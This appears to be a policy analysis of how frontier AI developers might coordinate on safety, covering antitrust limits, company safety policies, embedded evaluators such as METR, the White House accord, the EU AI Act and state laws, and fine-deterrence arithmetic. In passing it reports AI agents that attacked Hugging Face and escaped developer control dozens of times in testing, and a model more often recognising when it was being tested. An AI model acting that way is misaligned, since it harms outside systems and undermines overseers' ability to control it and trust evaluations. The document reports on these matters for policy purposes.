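US antitrust officials indicated in September that companies can already cooperate on safety, according to statements collected in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that his department was considering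 an update to cover AI, and that no company had yet asked for a meeting.

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google did not require one. Both could be right, since they may have meant different kinds of cooperation. The 2014 statement covers technical information such as signs of an attack, but Mondaq warns that it does not settle whether competitors may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

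An antitrust exemption proposed in Congress has the same limit. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. The proposal, by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Even if enacted in that form, it would not clearly protect an agreement to slow down.

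General guidance was also missing. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. *The "Safety" Cartel* says that the agencies asked for public comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any when the paper was published. In November, many of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still wanted guidance, though most opposed an exemption. One doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition, because a Supreme Court decision on professional engineers arguably forbids it.

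Agency guidance would not stop private lawsuits, although courts might find it persuasive. Felstead proposes that Congress allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent process with time limits and reviews. A government could also impose the rule itself, since companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with one another.

### Safety rules that protect incumbents

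Several officials doubt that coordination is necessary. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports a similar view from Europe. They would be right in a Harmony game, where each developer does best to comply whatever the others do, or if customers could recognize safer models and would pay more for them. They would be wrong in a prisoner's dilemma, so the legal dispute partly depends on which game the developers are in.

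The other objection is that established companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, argues that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. *The “Safety” Cartel* adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

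These worries are serious because a safety coalition and a cartel can use the same tools. Restricting markets and chips to members would stabilize an agreement by putting developers who stay outside at a disadvantage. It would also hurt a new company that wanted to join but could not afford the inspections. If inspections cost every member $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 20 percent.

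Rule-makers can reduce this risk by admitting any developer that accepts the checks, charging for inspections according to revenue, and letting independent experts set the thresholds. Mondaq also advises companies to limit the commercial information they exchange and to keep making their own business decisions. That advice suits a system for reporting incidents better than a joint slowdown, which would require the companies to agree on the pace of development.

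## How existing laws and company pledges measure up

Frontier developers now work under their own safety policies, agreements with outside assessors, a voluntary White House accord and several laws. Most of these require a developer to publish, test or report something, and none limits the pace of development. The table compares them as of December 2026.

| Arrangement | Can outsiders check it? | Who checks | What follows a breach | Coverage | Grounds for expecting rivals to comply |
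|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety policies | In part | Mostly the company itself | Criticism | One company each | Weak |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Largely | METR staff inside the company | A public report | One company | Fair, but only about Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | In part | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | Public reports, within limits | One company | Modest, and only about OpenAI |
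| White House accord | Hardly | An auditor each company picks | No set penalty | Six US companies | Weak |
| EU AI Act | Largely, for tests and documents | European Commission | Fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, or loss of the market | Developers that offer models in the EU | Fair |
| California's SB 53 | Largely, for documents and incident reports | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Large developers | Fair for paperwork, weak for restraint |
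| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | As in California | State attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Large developers | Untested |
| Illinois SB 315 | Through annual audits from 2028 | Auditors | Untested | Frontier developers | Untested |

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

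The clause lets OpenAI act as a sensible player would in an assurance game, complying while others do and protecting itself if they stop. It may have made the policy easier to adopt, because OpenAI would not be stuck as the only careful developer. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival has triggered the clause, and a single careless rival can trigger it. If each of five rivals has a 90 percent chance of keeping comparable safeguards, independently of the others, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one does not.

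OpenAI also judges its own models. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the company's report on two models it released late in 2026. OpenAI concluded that both had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that Astra was the first model it had released to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. It released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. The policy does produce information, including bad news, but it gives rivals much less assurance about the safeguards, because OpenAI decided for itself that they were strong enough. OpenAI also reported that Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than the previous version did, which will make OpenAI's future verdicts harder to trust.

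Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in the February 2026 version. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In terms of the games above, Anthropic was saying that S is worse than P, which is true in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma.

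In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But rivals cannot check what Anthropic believes, and the company already withdrew one promise of this kind in February. That withdrawal is fair evidence that an unverified promise lasts only as long as whoever made it thinks it worth keeping.

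Against this pessimism, Amodei argues that good practices spread because they help a company hire. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. He calls this a race to the top. If it works as he describes, a breach drives away a developer's talented staff, which lowers T without any regulator.

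The evidence is Amodei's own account of recruiting, though, and Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice to fit in. The mechanism also seems better suited to practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report, than to giving up a lead. Amodei does say that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

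### From the July letter to embedded evaluators

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, asked for tools to pace the field but did not commit any company to anything. People with influence over AI research signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination.

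The best argument for the letter is probably that it let a manager who privately feared a race see that senior people at rival companies feared it too, and that they knew others could see their names. But these senior people signed as individuals, and a shared wish for better tools is weak evidence that any company will slow down.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments finally seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step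 on its own.

The first step is much easier to take alone than the second. A company that hosts an embedded evaluator gives up some secrecy and staff time but can keep developing at full speed, so S is not far below R. Amodei presented the first step as the basis for verifying any later commitment to slow down. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that companies should set standards together while they wait for legislation, and that permanent evaluators would help.

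Sam Altman replied the same day. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea, and said OpenAI would adopt the approach. Anthropic moved first and its main rival promised to match it, with no penalty in place. However, neither CEO defined "employee-like", and Altman did not say when OpenAI would adopt the approach.

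Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly. Anthropic said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

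NPR noted that Accenture also has a business deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. Accenture therefore does not appear to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's independence condition. A rival would have reason to doubt a favorable report from a firm that earns money when Anthropic's products sell.

The agreement with METR in October was stronger. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms Anthropic eventually accepted:

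- Six METR employees have office space, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of models are off limits.
- Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions.
- METR can object to a redaction in public, without revealing what it covers.

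METR pays for its own part, so one of the doubts about Accenture doesn't apply to it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, and that METR's embedded team is not allowed to share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. These restrictions protect secrets, but they also keep Anthropic's evaluators from freely comparing notes with a rival's evaluators.

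Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in that tier.

### What METR found at Anthropic

A separate METR study, begun before the embedded team arrived, shows what such access can reveal. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei published his call to slow down during the study.

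Anthropic had not broken a rule, because no rule limited its pace. But a competitor reading the report would learn that Anthropic was speeding up while asking everyone to slow down. In an assurance game, that is a reason to think Anthropic less likely to show restraint, so honest verification can reduce trust as well as build it.

Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that a full account of what caused the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible. They illustrate the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, which arose here even though the company had invited the inspectors.

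### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors receive some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. These resources include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

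The agreements cover three tasks besides Apollo's pilot and METR's study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR is to test OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce examines OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps. Goodfire analyzes what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say this is not what Altman promised. In an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. METR had asked for access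 to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI's defense is that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that this is only a first phase, with relationships it expects to deepen over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to particular safety claims. That is a reasonable way to design an evaluation, because a team with a specific question and the right records may learn more in four months than a team with unrestricted access.

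Mowshowitz takes a middle position. He welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI entered voluntarily, and thinks the assessors were well chosen, but he says the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. He says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

The critics are right on the ordinary meaning of the words. Employees can read the company's internal messages and don't need approval for each conversation with a colleague. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the promise, though Mowshowitz doubts that either company has fully kept it. But Altman set no deadline and did not define what he was promising, so OpenAI can say it is still working to keep the promise.

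OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots and increase transparency. OpenAI gets these benefits whatever its rivals do. To that extent, giving outsiders access is a Harmony game and needs no agreement. The dispute is about further access that a company would not grant for its own benefit.

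### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of oversight:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
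- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no penalty for breaking it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also names no common auditor and specifies no single test method. Each company can therefore hire a different auditor and choose what to have tested, so a clean report for one company may not mean the same thing as a clean report for another. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they produced a shared test and published the results, rivals would have much better evidence of whether the others were complying.

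As a signal, the accord has the weakness Aumann identified. A company that planned to do very little would have signed it as readily as one that planned to do a lot, because signing had almost no downside and refusing the president would have been awkward. The accord may still have done some good. All six leaders signed the same text in public on the same day, so each knows what the others have endorsed. OpenAI's agreements in November were at least partly a response to it.

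The accord could also lead to legislation. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. In November, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The last two would be the first to limit the race itself.

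### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test it (including adversarially), reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

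The European Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluations. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. These powers apply to American and Chinese developers too if they offer their models in Europe. The Commission has less power over a model that a company keeps for its own research, since most duties begin when a model enters the market.

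California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US law on frontier developers, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) notes. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the European rules largely do not cover. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

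SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company writes them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the document that the state can enforce is not the one the company describes as its real policy. A cautious lawyer would advise this, because each promise added to the enforceable document is another one the company could be penalized for breaking. The penalty therefore discourages companies from setting ambitious rules as well as from breaking the rules they set.

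New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

None of these three laws makes a developer hire an outside evaluator before it releases a model. NPR reported in the fall of 2026 that no law anywhere required outside evaluations, and that the EU only recommends them. Illinois SB 315 will come closest, by requiring annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit can establish whether a company followed its procedures, but it would often come too late for anyone to respond to a breach, because a developer could skip its tests and release a model months before the auditor arrived.

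Without a legal right of access, evaluators have to accept whatever access companies offer. Palisade Research told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said companies can almost dictate terms. Government testers have the same problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not verify the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed a fix.

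### Whether the fines are large enough

Whether these penalties could change a developer's choice depends on how they compare with what it would gain from a breach. A rough estimate is possible for a company of OpenAI's size that skips four months of tests, on these assumptions:

- *Turnover* is $20 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that its annualized revenue passed that level in 2025. Treating this as a full year's turnover makes the European fine look larger than it would have been.
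- *The gain* is 10 percent more revenue for four months, half of it profit. Both figures are guesses.
- *Detection* has a probability of 0.5, which is also a guess.
- *The fine* is always the maximum for one violation. This favors the laws, since regulators often settle for less.

The gain from skipping the tests is then $20 billion × 4/12 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about $333 million, which corresponds to T − R = 1 in the running example. The last column below gives the expected fine in the same units. The expected fine must exceed 1 to deter a lone breach and 2 to make compliance the best choice whatever the rival does.

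| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine (dF) | dF in units of the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $300 million | 0.9 |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | 0.005 |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million | 0.002 |

On these assumptions, the European fine is slightly too small to deter a lone breach, and the state fines are far too small. California would have to prove about 670 separate violations for its fines to reach the lower threshold.

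The European result depends on the guesses. If the lead added only 5 percent to revenue, dF would be 1.8 and the developers would be in an assurance game, but if it added 20 percent, dF would be 0.45. Growth also weakens the fine, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover while the company gains from this year's sales. A company that had doubled its revenue in the meantime would also face a dF of 0.45. A lead may also last longer than four months if new customers stay.

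Losing the European market would hurt more. Suppose Europe provides 20 percent of revenue, and the Commission bars the model for a year. The company loses $4 billion in sales and, at the same margin, $2 billion in profit. With a detection probability of 0.5, the expected penalty is $1 billion, or 3 in the running example, which is enough to make compliance the best choice whatever rivals do. But if the company thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the Commission would impose the ban after finding a breach, the expected penalty drops to 0.3. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, so developers have little experience to help them estimate that chance.

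Fines also deter only what the law forbids. A developer that rushes its tests, reports them accurately and launches early may still comply with all of these statutes.

### The first large enforcement case

California sued OpenAI on November 16, the same day OpenAI announced its four assessors. The state's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on laws much older than SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on the allegations.

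California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). How a court counts violations could matter far more than that statutory amount. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. In consumer cases, California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation. If a court did that here and found that OpenAI had misled a million people about safety, the penalty would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

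Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Making companies give up profits won't fully deter them unless detection is certain, because a company that has to return its gains only half the time still profits on average. A court order to change the company's practices might do more, particularly if it came with inspections.

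OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found in its own work. If so, the case raises the expected penalty for OpenAI but doesn't change its rivals' payoffs, unless they expect to be sued next. The count of 80 incidents also came from OpenAI, so other developers may conclude that it is safer to look less closely or report less, which would lower d for everyone. Lighter penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly would reduce this problem.

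California has mixed incentives as an enforcer. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A state that depends this much on an industry might hesitate to punish it severely. But California did sue, and in 2025 Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and technical investigators, who should make the state more likely to detect violations.

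### Between the United States and China

No law or pledge described so far gives American or Chinese developers much reason to expect restraint in the other country. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, arguing that whoever wins AI wins, while Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips.

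The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to talk further. The agreement includes no limits, no inspections and no exchange of data on computing power. A hotline could still be useful during a false alarm. A government that noticed suspicious activity could ask about it before speeding up its own program, though it would then have to decide whether to believe the answer.
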